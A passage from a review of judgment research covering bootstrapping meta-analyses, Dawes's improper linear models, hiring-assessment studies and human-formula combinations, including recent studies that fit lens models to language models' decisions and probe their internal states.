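| Judges worked out the cue values | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.05 |

The gain almost disappears for experts. They were no more accurate than novices, but their average C was 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices, so an expert's departures from the usual weights are more often worth keeping than a novice's. But only 27 of the tasks involved experts, and those tasks tended to be less predictable, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

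Average C was also higher when judges had to work out the cue values themselves, for instance by looking at an X-ray (0.13, compared with 0.03 in other tasks). Karelaia and Hogarth think these judges were relying on information the researchers had not listed.

Laboratory tasks make up about four-fifths of the collection, and many of them put the judge at a disadvantage by design. The researchers generated the outcomes from the listed cues and added random error, so the judge could not have known anything about the outcomes that the equation left out. The field figure of 0.06 is a better guide to what a hospital or college could expect.

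Karelaia and Hogarth also used regression to separate the effects of these conditions. Bootstrapping helped more when the researchers provided the cue values, when the cues overlapped less, when the judges had less expertise and when the judges had no opportunity to learn the task. In their simple averages, the gain was larger with learning (0.10) than without (0.07), but the learning tasks were also more predictable (higher R_e), which by itself increases the gain.

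### A second meta-analysis with smaller gains

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out every study in which the judges received feedback or could learn, arguing that people rarely get feedback on their accuracy in real life. This rule excluded Yntema and Torgerson's experiment and left 35 studies with 52 tasks, 532 experts and 578 novices.

The mean gain was 0.07 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). It was 0.12 for novices (0.03 to 0.20) and 0.03 for experts (−0.07 to 0.10), so the data are compatible with no gain for experts. The mean gain was 0.00 for medical tasks, 0.02 for business, 0.11 for education and 0.14 for psychology.

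Kaufmann and Wittmann report that the model did better in 42 of the 52 tasks. Their list of individual results, rounded to two decimals, is a little less favourable, with 35 gains, six ties and eleven losses.

Four of the ties come from one study of weather forecasting, in which two experts and two students predicted temperature and rainfall. The largest losses, between 0.14 and 0.19, come from Grebstein's Rorschach study, which used ten cues and only 30 patients. The largest gains, 0.73 and 0.67, come from eight students in one study who predicted other students' scores on an attitude scale. Kaufmann and Wittmann note that Camerer's review gave a gain of 0.08 for the same study. Without that study's four results, the overall mean would fall from 0.07 to about 0.06.

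The confidence intervals are about as wide as the interval around an ordinary correlation would be if each judge counted as one case. But a gain is the difference between two correlations that usually rise and fall together, so the true uncertainty may well be smaller.

Kaufmann and Wittmann respond to the wide intervals by pointing out that most of their credibility intervals exclude zero. This is not convincing, because a credibility interval in this kind of meta-analysis estimates how much the true gain varies from task to task, while the question about experts is how precisely the studies have measured the average gain.

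They then corrected the lens model terms for measurement error and other statistical artefacts, using the 44 tasks with enough information. The estimated gain rose from 0.07 to 0.23 overall and from 0.01 to 0.35 in medicine. They regard the corrected figures as more accurate and conclude that earlier reviews may have underestimated bootstrapping.

Correcting for some errors is reasonable. A noisy criterion, like the supervisors' ratings in the hiring studies, makes the difference between judge and model look smaller than it is. But such noise cannot plausibly explain why the gain rises from 0.07 to 0.23. Correcting for it alone would have that effect only if the criterion's reliability were about 0.09, meaning that 91 per cent of its variation was error. Most of the increase must therefore come from corrections to other terms, which depend on how reliable the researchers assume each measure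 to be.

Corrected figures also assume perfect measurements, which nobody has. A college has to work with fallible interview ratings, so a model that would be excellent with perfect ones doesn't help it. Correcting for the judge's own unreliability would make even less sense, because bootstrapping removes that unreliability, and a judge without it would not need a model.

Whether experts or novices appear to gain more from bootstrapping depends on the method of analysis. In the second analysis, experts gained more than novices both before correction (0.13 against 0.02) and after it (0.22 against 0.17), whereas the first analysis found that novices gained more. Kaufmann and Wittmann warn that the two analyses use slightly different samples and are not directly comparable. They also point out that only the weather study tested experts and novices on the same tasks. Their data don't establish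 that bootstrapping mainly helps novices, though the claim is plausible because experts tend to have a higher C.

### Bootstrapping in unfamiliar places

Hardy and colleagues tested bootstrapping where it is most useful, when there are no outcomes for the new cases. Often there is still a formula for a similar population. For example, an ice-cream company opening its first shop abroad can consult the sales model for its shops at home. The researchers showed people the old formula's prediction for a similar case, asked them for their own estimate for the new case, and then fitted a model to those estimates.

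In a preregistered experiment, 1,440 people in the United States estimated the average high temperature in each month of the year for three cities: one in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, and one in the southern hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed. Half of the participants worked alone. The others first picked one of 18 large American cities and saw a curve fitted to its real temperatures. None of the participants received feedback.

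Hardy and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's twelve estimates for each city and used the curve in place of the estimates. The table gives average errors in degrees Fahrenheit.

| City to predict | Error alone | Error with an American city's curve | Reduction from the curve | Reduction from the curve and bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.5 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
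| Elsewhere in the north | 15.9 | 12.5 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Southern hemisphere | 17.9 | 15.9 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

The American curve helped most with the estimates to which it was most relevant. Bootstrapping had no clear effect on the estimates for American cities, but reduced the error by a further 0.7 degrees in the second row and 1.3 degrees in the third, probably because people who know little about a place give more erratic estimates, which leaves more noise to remove. On average, bootstrapping reduced the error by 0.75 degrees for people who worked alone and by 0.63 degrees for those who had seen a curve.

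This version of the method is looser than Goldberg's. The only cue is the month, and each model smooths the same twelve estimates it was fitted to, so the experiment does not test whether a person's policy carries over to new cases. A much simpler method worked about as well: replacing each estimate with the average of the person's estimates for the months before and after. The experiment is good evidence that people's estimates contain removable noise, but it provides little evidence about how well people weight several cues. Hardy and colleagues had excluded 196 people for careless or absurd answers in a practice round, and bootstrapping might have helped these people even more.

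They also checked whether people's adjustments improved the American curve's predictions. The adjustments made the predictions worse for cities in the United States and made little difference on average for cities in the southern hemisphere. The result for other cities in the northern hemisphere was in between.

Participants in the top tenth on a weather quiz did better. Their adjustments greatly reduced the error for cities in the Southern Hemisphere, presumably because they knew that the seasons are reversed there, which the curve did not reflect. But even these participants made the curve slightly worse for American cities, where it was already good and they had no comparable fact to add. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it fits the idea that overrides help when people have decisive information that the model lacks.

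### What the model copies and what it loses

Removing noise does not correct a judge's consistent errors. If an admissions officer habitually takes 0.3 grade points off the predictions for applicants from rural schools, and school type is one of the cues, the equation will include the same penalty. It will also apply the penalty to the occasional rural applicant whom the officer would have treated fairly.

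Leaving the type of school out of the equation may not solve the problem. Suppose rural applicants have lower test scores on average. The officer's low predictions for them will then lead the regression to give test scores more weight than the officer does. Part of the penalty stays in the equation, and it now also lowers the predictions for applicants from city schools who have low scores.

The model also loses the exceptions that the judge is right to make, such as allowing for an applicant's illness that only the officer knows about. In the studies, losing these exceptions usually reduced accuracy less than the model's consistency increased it, but for experts the two effects were nearly equal. A college could record both the officer's prediction and the model's, and ask the officer to explain any large difference.

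Bootstrapping is best as a temporary measure. Once the college has recorded enough grades, it can fit a formula to them, and Goldberg's data suggest that most of the improvement comes from doing this. Even without outcomes, the judge's weights may not be needed, since later reanalyses found that arbitrary weights often do as well.

### Language models as judges

Researchers can now apply the same analysis to language models, which can judge thousands of cases. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) fitted one equation to an organisation's records and another to a language model's decisions on the same cases. They compared the weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the relative weights are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

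Their first organisation was the European Court of Human Rights. They took 1,000 decisions on whether a country had violated the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation. They described each case with 45 yes-or-no cues, such as problems with delay or access to a lawyer, and had ten language models decide the same cases. The similarity between the models' cue weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Neither price nor performance on general benchmarks predicted this similarity. Models with weights closer to the court's also agreed with its decisions more often, with a correlation of 0.85.

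Three of the models improved significantly when told which cues the court had weighted heavily. GPT-5.4-nano rose from −0.21 to about 0.70. Showing a model how its own weights differed from the court's had less consistent effects, and made Grok 4.1 Fast much worse. Similarly, lens model studies of people found that information about the task helped them, but descriptions of their own weights did not.

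GPT-5.4-mini's similarity score, the highest of any model, calls for caution because Weller and Barkett also used that model to read the decisions and code the cues. It may have had an advantage in interpreting cases it had described itself. Cosine similarity is stricter than G, which can stay high when a judge weights the wrong one of two overlapping cues.

The second dataset, a widely used collection of 1,000 German credit records, gave a very different result. On a balanced set of 600 cases, five language models agreed with the recorded classification 44 to 54 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A regression reached 71.5 per cent. The models' similarity to the bank's weights was between −0.25 and 0.06, and telling them the weights raised it to 0.21 at most. DeepSeek-v3.2 was far stricter than GPT-5.4-mini, rating 5.5 per cent of applicants as good risks compared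 with 68 per cent, but the two were almost equally accurate.

However, an equation based on the cues could predict each of these language models' decisions well enough to rank an accepted case above a rejected one more than 90 per cent of the time. In lens model terms, consistency was high but matching was poor. Replacing such a language model with an equation fitted to its decisions would gain almost nothing, because there is little noise to remove and the equation would keep the wrong weights.

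A bank might not want a language model to match its old weights. The equation for the credit records gave the applicant's sex and marital status about as much weight as housing or property, and it also included foreign-worker status. The language models relied less on these personal characteristics. Weller and Barkett treat the records as the bank's past decisions and suggest using the comparison to audit them. That reading is open to doubt because, according to other descriptions of the data, the labels record whether borrowers kept up their payments. If so, the equation is an ordinary formula for predicting repayment, and its weights are not direct evidence of whether the bank's staff discriminated.

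All these studies use a judge's decisions to infer how the judge uses cues, which is the only possible method with people. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, also looked inside the language model. He divided the judge's half of Brunswik's diagram into two lenses. In the first, the model turns a text into internal numerical states, and in the second it turns those states into an answer. To examine the first lens, he used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the truth from the internal states. If a probe succeeds and the model's answer is wrong, the information was present in the states but was not reflected in the answer.

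The main task was to say whether a person or an AI system wrote a German text. Laubrock tested six models with publicly available weights, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked AI texts as more human than human ones. On average, post-training made the answers worse at telling the texts apart.

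Post-training had the opposite effect on a second task, judging whether statements containing a negation were true. The probes were nearly perfect in every model, but several models answered badly until post-training corrected them.

The authorship result resembles Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, where a formula recovered information that the pathologists' overall ratings had lost. Einhorn's formula needed recorded outcomes, and a probe likewise needs known answers, which makes the probe a statistical formula with unusual cues and not a model of the judge. A probe also needs access to the language model's internal states, which a hospital that rents a commercial chatbot does not normally have.

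A language model's stated confidence sometimes contains part of the information missing from its yes-or-no answers. In a pilot study, Laubrock asked four commercial models whether short chat messages were AI-written. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written some of them. Claude Opus 4.6 identified at most 14 per cent of its own messages as AI-written. But when it rated its confidence, it ranked a random AI message above a random human one 69 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the wording of the question. A user who saw only the yes-or-no answers would have concluded that the model could not tell the difference.

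Laubrock tried to correct the second lens by adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a model's training data. The model's answers improved for newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but began to point in the wrong direction for chat messages.

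## Reanalyses and simulations with crude weights

Bootstrapping keeps a judge's usual weights and removes the noise. Any set of weights is free of noise when a college applies it the same way to every applicant, so the success of bootstrapping does not show that the judge's weights are good. In the early 1970s Dawes therefore tried weights that nobody had reason to think were good.

An *improper linear model* is a weighted sum of cues whose weights are not fitted to the criterion. The weights may be equal, random or taken from a judge, so a model of the judge is also improper. Dawes gives the example of predicting whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they make love. In a Missouri study, one partner in each of 42 couples kept count of both. All 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love, compared with only two of the 30 happy couples.

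### Old data, new weights

Dawes first reported the idea in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), and he and Bernard Corrigan published it in a journal in 1974. They took data sets in which researchers had already compared judges with models of those judges. They standardised each cue, which means rescaling it to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without this step, a test score in the hundreds would outweigh a grade average between 3 and 4. They also reversed cues where necessary, so that higher values would be expected to go with higher outcomes. Then they drew each weight at random from a bell curve, dropped any minus sign, and repeated this 10,000 times for each data set.

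The table gives the average correlations with the criterion from Dawes's 1979 article.

| Prediction | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Regression, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Illinois grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
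| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Worth of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Only the regressions needed a test on new cases. For that test, the researchers estimated the weights on one group and applied them to another. The last column shows each regression's score on the same cases used to estimate its weights.

Equal weights predicted better than the average judge and the average model of the judge in every row. They also did better than regression on new cases in three of the four rows that allow the comparison, but two of those rows use the same 90 students and the same cues. Only five of Goldberg's 29 clinicians, and none of the Illinois students, did better than equal weights.

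The Oregon row is the weakest evidence. The admissions committee had changed its rating scale over the years, so the committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.56. The regression's fall from 0.54 to 0.38 is also suspiciously large. Dawes fitted three weights to half of the students, and overfitting on that scale should reduce 0.54 only to about 0.49. The rest of the fall may come from how the students happened to be divided.

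### Why crude weights do well

Suppose the best formula for predicting grades is 0.6 × class rank + 0.3 × test score, with both cues standardised. A college that doesn't know this simply adds the two cues. If the cues are uncorrelated, the covariance between the two sums is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. The best sum has a variance of 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45 and the equal-weight sum has a variance of 2, so the correlation between them is

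0.9 / √(0.45 × 2) = 0.95

If the cues correlate at 0.5, the covariance rises to 1.35 and the variances to 0.63 and 3, and the correlation is 0.98. Students with a high rank then tend to have a high test score, so it matters less which of the two the college emphasises.

Neither cue is correlated with the best formula's errors, so the accuracy of the equal-weight sum is R_e times the correlation between that sum and the best one. Equal weights lower accuracy from 0.67 to 0.64 when the cues are uncorrelated, and from 0.79 to 0.78 when they correlate at 0.5.

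The losses are small because they grow with the square of the error in the weights. For uncorrelated cues, the loss in explained variance is the sum of the squared errors. Replacing weights of 0.6 and 0.3 with 0.45 and 0.45 makes two errors of 0.15. Each lowers the explained variance by 0.0225, so it falls from 0.45 to 0.405. Errors half as large would reduce it by a quarter as much. Dawes calls this a *flat maximum*, a term he borrows from the psychologists von Winterfeldt and Edwards. Even if the college reversed the weights and gave the test twice the weight of class rank, its sum would still correlate 0.80 with the best one.

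There is also a mathematical reason why equal weights beat the average set of random weights. If k standardised cues have correlations r₁ to r_k with the outcome, and the average correlation between the cues is r̄, their sum has a correlation with the outcome of

(r₁ + … + r_k) / √(k + k(k − 1)r̄)

The denominator cannot exceed k, so the sum is at least as accurate as the cues are on average. The same argument applies to random sums, because averaging all of them gives the equal-weight sum.

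### Errors in fitted weights

So far we have assumed that the college knows the best weights. In practice it has to estimate them, and the estimates reflect chance patterns, and a few extreme cases can shift them. Equal weights avoid both problems. Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per cue to predict new cases better than equal weights do.

The number of cases regression needs to beat equal weights depends on how predictable the outcome is. With ten uncorrelated cues, five of which should get twice the weight of the other five, the equal-weight sum again correlates 0.95 with the best weighted sum. If the best formula has an accuracy of 0.75, regression overtakes equal weights at about 75 cases. If its accuracy is only 0.50, which is closer to what psychologists usually achieve, regression needs about 260.

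Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, tried to show that equal weights lose little even when the best weights are known exactly. He assumed that every cue points in the right direction and that the cues correlate positively with one another, conditions he thought most people building a formula would accept. His theorem covers k uncorrelated standardised cues whose true weights are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75. Wainer calculates that giving every cue a weight of 0.5 instead leads to an expected loss of explained variance of less than k/96.

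The figure should be k/48, because the variance of a uniform distribution that is 0.5 wide is 0.5²/12, or 1/48. The range of weights also typically limits the theorem to at most three cues, because with four the formula would on average have to explain more than 100 per cent of the variance. With three, the explained variance falls on average from about 81 to 75 per cent, which is still a modest loss.

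Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth had studied the same question in 1975. They recommended equal weights for small samples, but not for samples large enough to show with statistical confidence that the true weights differ. Wainer disagreed about the large samples and thought that predictions very rarely call for unequal weights.

Goldberg's data support Einhorn and Hogarth. With 861 patients and eleven test scores, regression had an accuracy of 0.46 on new cases, compared with 0.34 for equal weights. Equal weights therefore explained almost half less variance than regression did. A hospital that had those records would have no good reason to ignore them.

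### Where crude weights fail

The next table gives the correlation between the crude sum and the best sum for the two-cue formula when Wainer's conditions do not hold.

| Correlation between rank and test score | Equal weights | Equal weights, test score given the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Giving a cue the wrong sign reduces accuracy much more than giving it the wrong weight. The loss is greatest when the cues are positively correlated, because the formula then subtracts one good measure from another. When cues are negatively correlated, even correct signs don't guarantee a good result. Selection often causes negative correlations. If a college admits people with low test scores only when their school grades are excellent, scores and grades will correlate negatively among its students.

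Conflicting cues may also explain why equal weights did poorly with Goldberg's patients. Psychosis was more likely the higher a patient scored on the schizophrenia scale and the lower they scored on the depression scale. If patients in great distress tend to score high on both, reversing the depression scale produces two negatively correlated cues.

A cue can correlate positively with the outcome and still have a negative weight in the best formula. Suppose the best formula gives two cues weights of 0.8 and −0.2, and the cues correlate at 0.5. The second cue then has a correlation of 0.20 with the outcome, so any sensible person would give it a positive weight. But an equal-weight sum of the two cues correlates only 0.72 with the best formula. Wainer recognised this problem and advised checking for large negative weights in a preliminary regression, but that regression requires recorded outcomes.

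Equal weights also do badly when one cue matters far more than the rest. If one cue has a true weight of 0.6 and nine others have weights of 0.05, all uncorrelated, the best formula has an accuracy of 0.62 and the equal-weight sum only 0.33. A judge who knows which cue is important could easily do better than the equal-weight sum.

Finally, no weighted sum works if whether a cue raises or lowers the outcome depends on another cue. A treatment that helps young patients and harms old ones to the same extent has no effect on average, so a formula that only adds up age and treatment would miss its effects. This problem did not arise with the ellipses, because their worth always rose with each property. Dawes calls such a relationship *conditionally monotone* and thinks people can usually code cues so that it holds.

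### The challenge to bootstrapping

In 1971 Dawes explained bootstrapping as a way of extracting a judge's sound principles from the judge's erratic application of them. A year later he wrote "I was wrong". He had realised that he had compared the model only with the judge. To show that the model captures expertise, he also had to compare it with other, equally consistent formulas.

On that comparison, the judges' weights show little advantage. Random weights did better than the model of the judge in three of the five rows, though by only 0.01 in one of them, and worse in the other two. The judges' weights beat random weights most clearly in the ellipses row, where people learned the right answer after every estimate, but equal weights did better than both.

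Correct signs and consistency could therefore account for most of bootstrapping's success. Dawes said only that this *may* be the explanation, because he was reluctant to give up the idea that a model could distil what an expert knows. The signs are also a form of knowledge. In these studies the researchers supplied them in advance, whereas a model of the judge has to infer them from the judge's predictions.

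If a college has no recorded grades but its staff agree on which cues matter and in which direction, they can add up the standardised cues. This is easier than collecting dozens of predictions and fitting an equation to them, and probably at least as accurate. A model of the judge is more useful if the staff have good reason to think that one cue dominates, or if they can make judgments but cannot explain which cues they use.

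### Random weights against hiring experts

Dawes and Corrigan reported only the average accuracy of their random weights, which could hide some very inaccurate sets. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, examined the whole range of accuracy. They obtained records on 847 candidates for management jobs at a financial company and a food retailer. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed each candidate through interviews, tests, a group discussion and a simulated in-tray. The psychologists rated the candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then overall. The criterion was a supervisor's later rating of the candidate's work.

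Yu and Kuncel drew seven random positive weights, applied them to every candidate's seven ratings, and repeated this 10,000 times. In a second simulation, they drew new weights for each candidate.

| Sample | Expert's overall rating | Same random weights for everyone: average (range) | New random weights for each candidate: average | Simple sum | Regression, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
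| Financial company, 231 candidates | 0.17 | 0.18 (0.10 to 0.22) | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Food retailer, 195 candidates | 0.16 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.40) | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Food retailer, 421 candidates | 0.13 | 0.24 (0.15 to 0.29) | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

At the food retailer, all 10,000 sets of random weights predicted better than the experts in both samples. At the financial company, 77 per cent did, but the average difference was only 0.01. The usual correction for chance fitting reduces the regression's 0.25 at the financial company to about 0.18, no better than the simple sum.

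For the food retailer, random weights were on average slightly more accurate than the simple sum. Yu and Kuncel also report that random weights beat the sum in only about a third of the simulations, which is hard to reconcile with those averages. It seems safest to treat the two methods as about equally accurate.

Yu and Kuncel conclude that inconsistency drastically reduced the experts' accuracy, noting that at the food retailer the experts did only about as well as weights that changed with every candidate. But this second simulation is a poor model of an inconsistent expert, because the seven weights did not have to add up to a fixed total. A candidate could get a high score just by drawing large weights. If the ratings had an average of zero and did not correlate negatively, changing the weights each time would have reduced accuracy by at most about 13 per cent. In the simulation it fell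 by about half, so most of the loss came from the changing totals.

The lens model equation also suggests that noise does not fully explain the experts' low accuracy. If the experts had weighted the seven ratings about as well as the simple sum does and had no other valid information, their R_s would have to be about 0.5 in the first food retailer sample to bring their accuracy down to 0.16, compared with an average R_s of 0.80 in lens model studies. Perhaps irrelevant impressions also influenced the experts, or they used the overall scale differently from one another. If the companies relied on the overall ratings when hiring, selection would also have lowered the experts' correlation more than the sum's, as it may have done in Dawes's admissions study.

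The strongest reply to such studies is that experts, unlike a fixed set of weights, adapt their judgment to the job and the organisation. Yu and Kuncel quote two defenders of expert assessment, Silzer and Jeanneret, who argued in 2011 that assessors can integrate information about a person in ways virtually impossible for a mechanical method. *Testing the value of expert insight* (2022) examined this claim with assessments from many organisations and found no evidence that the average assessor successfully tailored judgments to a particular organisation. In every organisation, the experts predicted job performance less accurately than a simple sum, a regression or a linear model of expert judgment.

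### What is left for people

In 1972 Dawes gave the human judge no role in making such predictions except choosing which cues to include. By 1979 he was putting more emphasis on this exception, arguing that people choose the cues, know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and can turn a messy observation into a usable number. He compared this skill to chess, where a grandmaster considers no more moves than a lesser expert but knows which moves to look at.

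Choosing cues is difficult when all of them count equally, because adding a weak one can reduce accuracy. If the college adds a third cue unrelated to grades and to the other two cues, the accuracy of its equal-weight sum falls from 0.64 to 0.52. A third cue uncorrelated with the first two must have a correlation of more than about 0.20 with grades to make the sum more accurate. Regression with plenty of data would give a useless cue a weight near zero.

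Dawes's main practical example is a dispute about ammunition in Denver. In 1974 the police wanted a hollow-point bullet more likely to stop an attacker, while civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts to argue for particular bullets. Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked policymakers what a bullet should do and, separately, asked ballistics experts what each bullet does. The policymakers named three considerations (stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders), and the experts rated the bullets on each. Since the policymakers could not agree on weights, Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. They found a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one in use, and the city council accepted it.

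The example shows the value of dividing up the work, but it is weaker evidence for equal weights. All but eight of the bullets were clearly worse than some other bullet, and Dawes acknowledges that any weighting would have picked one of the eight. The equal weights were also less neutral than they appear, because whoever draws up the list of cues can shift the result by listing one concern twice. Here, the ratings for injury and danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so counting both gave what they had in common two-thirds of the total weight.

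### Has machine learning changed the result?

Dawes and Corrigan compared only weighted sums. A machine-learning system can also learn curved relationships and interactions between cues, which in theory can make a large difference. Suppose ability and motivation are unrelated, and students pass only if they are above average in both. A system that learned this rule would predict perfectly, while the best weighted sum would correlate only 0.65 with the outcome.

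Measurement error reduces the advantage of a more complex system over a weighted sum. Dawes and Mark Gold examined a rule of this kind and found that errors in the cues blur its sharp corner, so the best boundary between passing and failing becomes closer to a straight line. If half the variation in each measured cue is error, the best possible system in the example has an accuracy of 0.51 and the best weighted sum 0.46. The system also has to learn the shape of the rule from past cases, which takes more data than estimating two weights. A college with a few hundred records and some noisy ratings may therefore gain nothing from a more complex formula, while a bank with millions of accurately recorded payments has much more to gain, particularly if the effect of one cue depends on another.

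Machine learning poses a bigger challenge to Dawes's account of what people contribute. He wrote that a linear model cannot replace the expert in deciding what to look for. That was true of formulas that weighted a pathologist's ratings of nine features of a slide. A system trained on labelled X-rays finds its own cues in the image, so it takes over part of the job that Dawes reserved for experts. People still have to choose the outcome and the past cases from which the system learns.

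## Experiments in which a judge and a formula are combined

A machine-learning system may find its own cues in an X-ray, but the hospital that buys it still employs doctors who form opinions about the same patients. The hospital can use those opinions in three ways, and evidence that one works is little evidence that the others do. It can ask doctors to rate particular features and let a formula weight the ratings. It can average the doctor's prediction and the formula's, using weights fixed in advance. Or it can show the doctor the formula's prediction and let the doctor make the final decision.

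### Judges as a source of cues

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer argued that Meehl's question covered only half the problem, because a person can contribute by collecting information as well as by combining it. He classified prediction methods by how they collected information and how they combined it, and compared them across 45 studies. *A Test of Sawyer's Model for the Comparison of Predictive Methods* (Pederson, 1974) reproduces the results. The last three columns show how often each method did significantly better than, about as well as, or significantly worse than the method it was compared with.

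| Information comes from | Who combines it | Comparisons | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's observations | Person | 8 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| People's observations | Rule | 12 | 8% | 76% | 16% |
| Tests and records | Person | 12 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Tests and records | Rule | 32 | 31% | 69% | 0% |
| Both | Person | 24 | 0% | 63% | 37% |
| Both | Rule | 10 | 60% | 40% | 0% |

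Sawyer found that people who had both kinds of information never did significantly better than the alternative. Rules that used both kinds never did worse, and they did better in six comparisons out of ten. Clinicians who received a mechanical prediction along with everything else also predicted less accurately than a rule that used both kinds.

The percentages do not rank the methods reliably, because the methods were not all compared with the same alternatives, and the best result rests on only ten comparisons. Robert Holt, a clinical psychologist, also objected that some of the formulas had never been tested on new cases, that some of the "clinicians" did not deserve the name, and that many of the studies were too small to detect a difference. Above all, he thought the comparison unfair, because a statistician gets to try out the cues on a preliminary sample and a clinician does not. He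 proposed letting clinicians make predictions for a first sample, study which ones were right and which were wrong, and then predict for a second. John Campbell and his colleagues replied in 1970 that this was essentially the statistical method. Their reply is only partly fair, because Holt's clinicians would have learned from recorded outcomes, much as a formula is fitted to them, but a person would still have done some of the judging.

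Pederson tested four of Sawyer's six methods on the same people, which Sawyer could not do. At a Canadian government assessment centre, candidates for management jobs took tests, had interviews and worked through simulated tasks. Supervisors rated them six months after they started work. Pederson found no significant difference between the methods for any of the five qualities he studied.

His figures for decision making, from two samples of 54 people, show why. The assessors' overall judgment correlated 0.22 with the supervisors' ratings in one sample and −0.02 in the other. An equation that used test scores and assessors' ratings reached 0.37 and 0.39 on the people it was fitted to, but only 0.14 and 0.21 on the other sample. A single rating of how each candidate had handled a simulated in-tray did better than that equation on new cases, at 0.33 and 0.27, presumably because it needed no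 fitted weights. With 54 people, however, a correlation must be about 0.27 to differ significantly from zero, so the study could have distinguished between the methods only if the differences were very large.

Pederson also describes larger studies of assessment centres. At IBM, tests alone had a multiple correlation of 0.45 with managers' later increases in responsibility, and adding assessors' ratings and the results of exercises raised it to 0.62. The assessors' overall rating reached only 0.37. Nobody tested the formula's weights on new cases, however, so some of its advantage may be due to chance fitting. In a study of nearly 6,000 people at the Bell telephone companies, where chance fitting can hardly matter, the gap almost disappeared. A statistical combination of all the data reached 0.463, compared with 0.44 for the assessors' overall judgment. The behavioural assessments alone reached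 0.461, almost as high as the full combination.

So assessors can supply useful cues and also combine them almost as well as an equation does. In Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, by contrast, the pathologists' overall ratings were almost useless. Dawes reported in 1979 that some of the ratings correlated with the survival of the 193 patients in the wrong direction. Dawes and colleagues point out that the formula predicted survival better even though it had only the features the pathologists had coded, while the pathologists could see everything on the slide.

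The two cases may differ because the judges knew different amounts about the outcome. Assessors at a telephone company have some idea of what the company rewards, and their opinions may influence who gets promoted. A pathologist in the 1960s looked at slides and rarely found out how long each patient lived.

### Averaging by a fixed rule

A company that sells clothes by catalogue must decide how many of each item to order before it knows what customers will buy. It can use a statistical model based on past sales, or it can ask its buyers. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, studied five business forecasting situations of this kind. *Effective Judgmental Forecasting in the Context of Fashion Products* describes their work with catalogue buyers, whose predictions improved when a rule gave the model and the buyer equal weight. *Producing more efficient demand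 forecasts* points out that, unlike in ordinary business practice, nobody at these companies adjusted the model's forecast by hand.

Blattberg and Hoch treated the part of each manager's forecasts that the model's variables could not explain, the v of the lens model equation, as the manager's intuition. They could then check whether v helped to predict sales.

In all five situations the combination was more accurate than either the model or the manager. On average, it raised R² by 0.09 over the better of the two, an improvement of 16 per cent. These figures imply that the better single forecast explained roughly 56 per cent of the variance and the combination roughly 65 per cent. The formula for added value gives an unmodelled agreement (C) of about 0.45 if the model was the better forecaster, and a higher C if the managers were, because the combination then improved on the model by more.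 In lens model studies, even experts average a C of only 0.17.

A plain average can capture much of this benefit without anyone estimating weights. When two forecasts are equally accurate and have a correlation of ρ with each other, averaging them on the same scale multiplies R² by

2 / (1 + ρ)

If the correlation ρ between the two forecasts is 0.72, averaging them increases R² by 16 per cent, as much as Blattberg and Hoch's combinations did. The gain falls to zero when ρ is 1, because the forecasts then contain the same information. A second forecast is therefore most useful when it is accurate for different reasons from the first, and a company that trains its buyers to think like the model will lose that benefit.

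Blattberg and Hoch's managers knew things about the products that were not in the database, an advantage that Meehl's rules forbid, so their result need not contradict the decades of research in which judges added almost nothing. Blattberg and Hoch counted this inside information as part of intuition. Dawes and colleagues would rather add it to the model, as they recommend for doctors' impressions of patients.

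That advice works for facts that come up repeatedly. It helps less when a fashion buyer senses that a colour is going out of style but can't say why. With a fixed mix, the company can use such knowledge without putting it into words, as long as the buyer's past forecasts show that it is useful.

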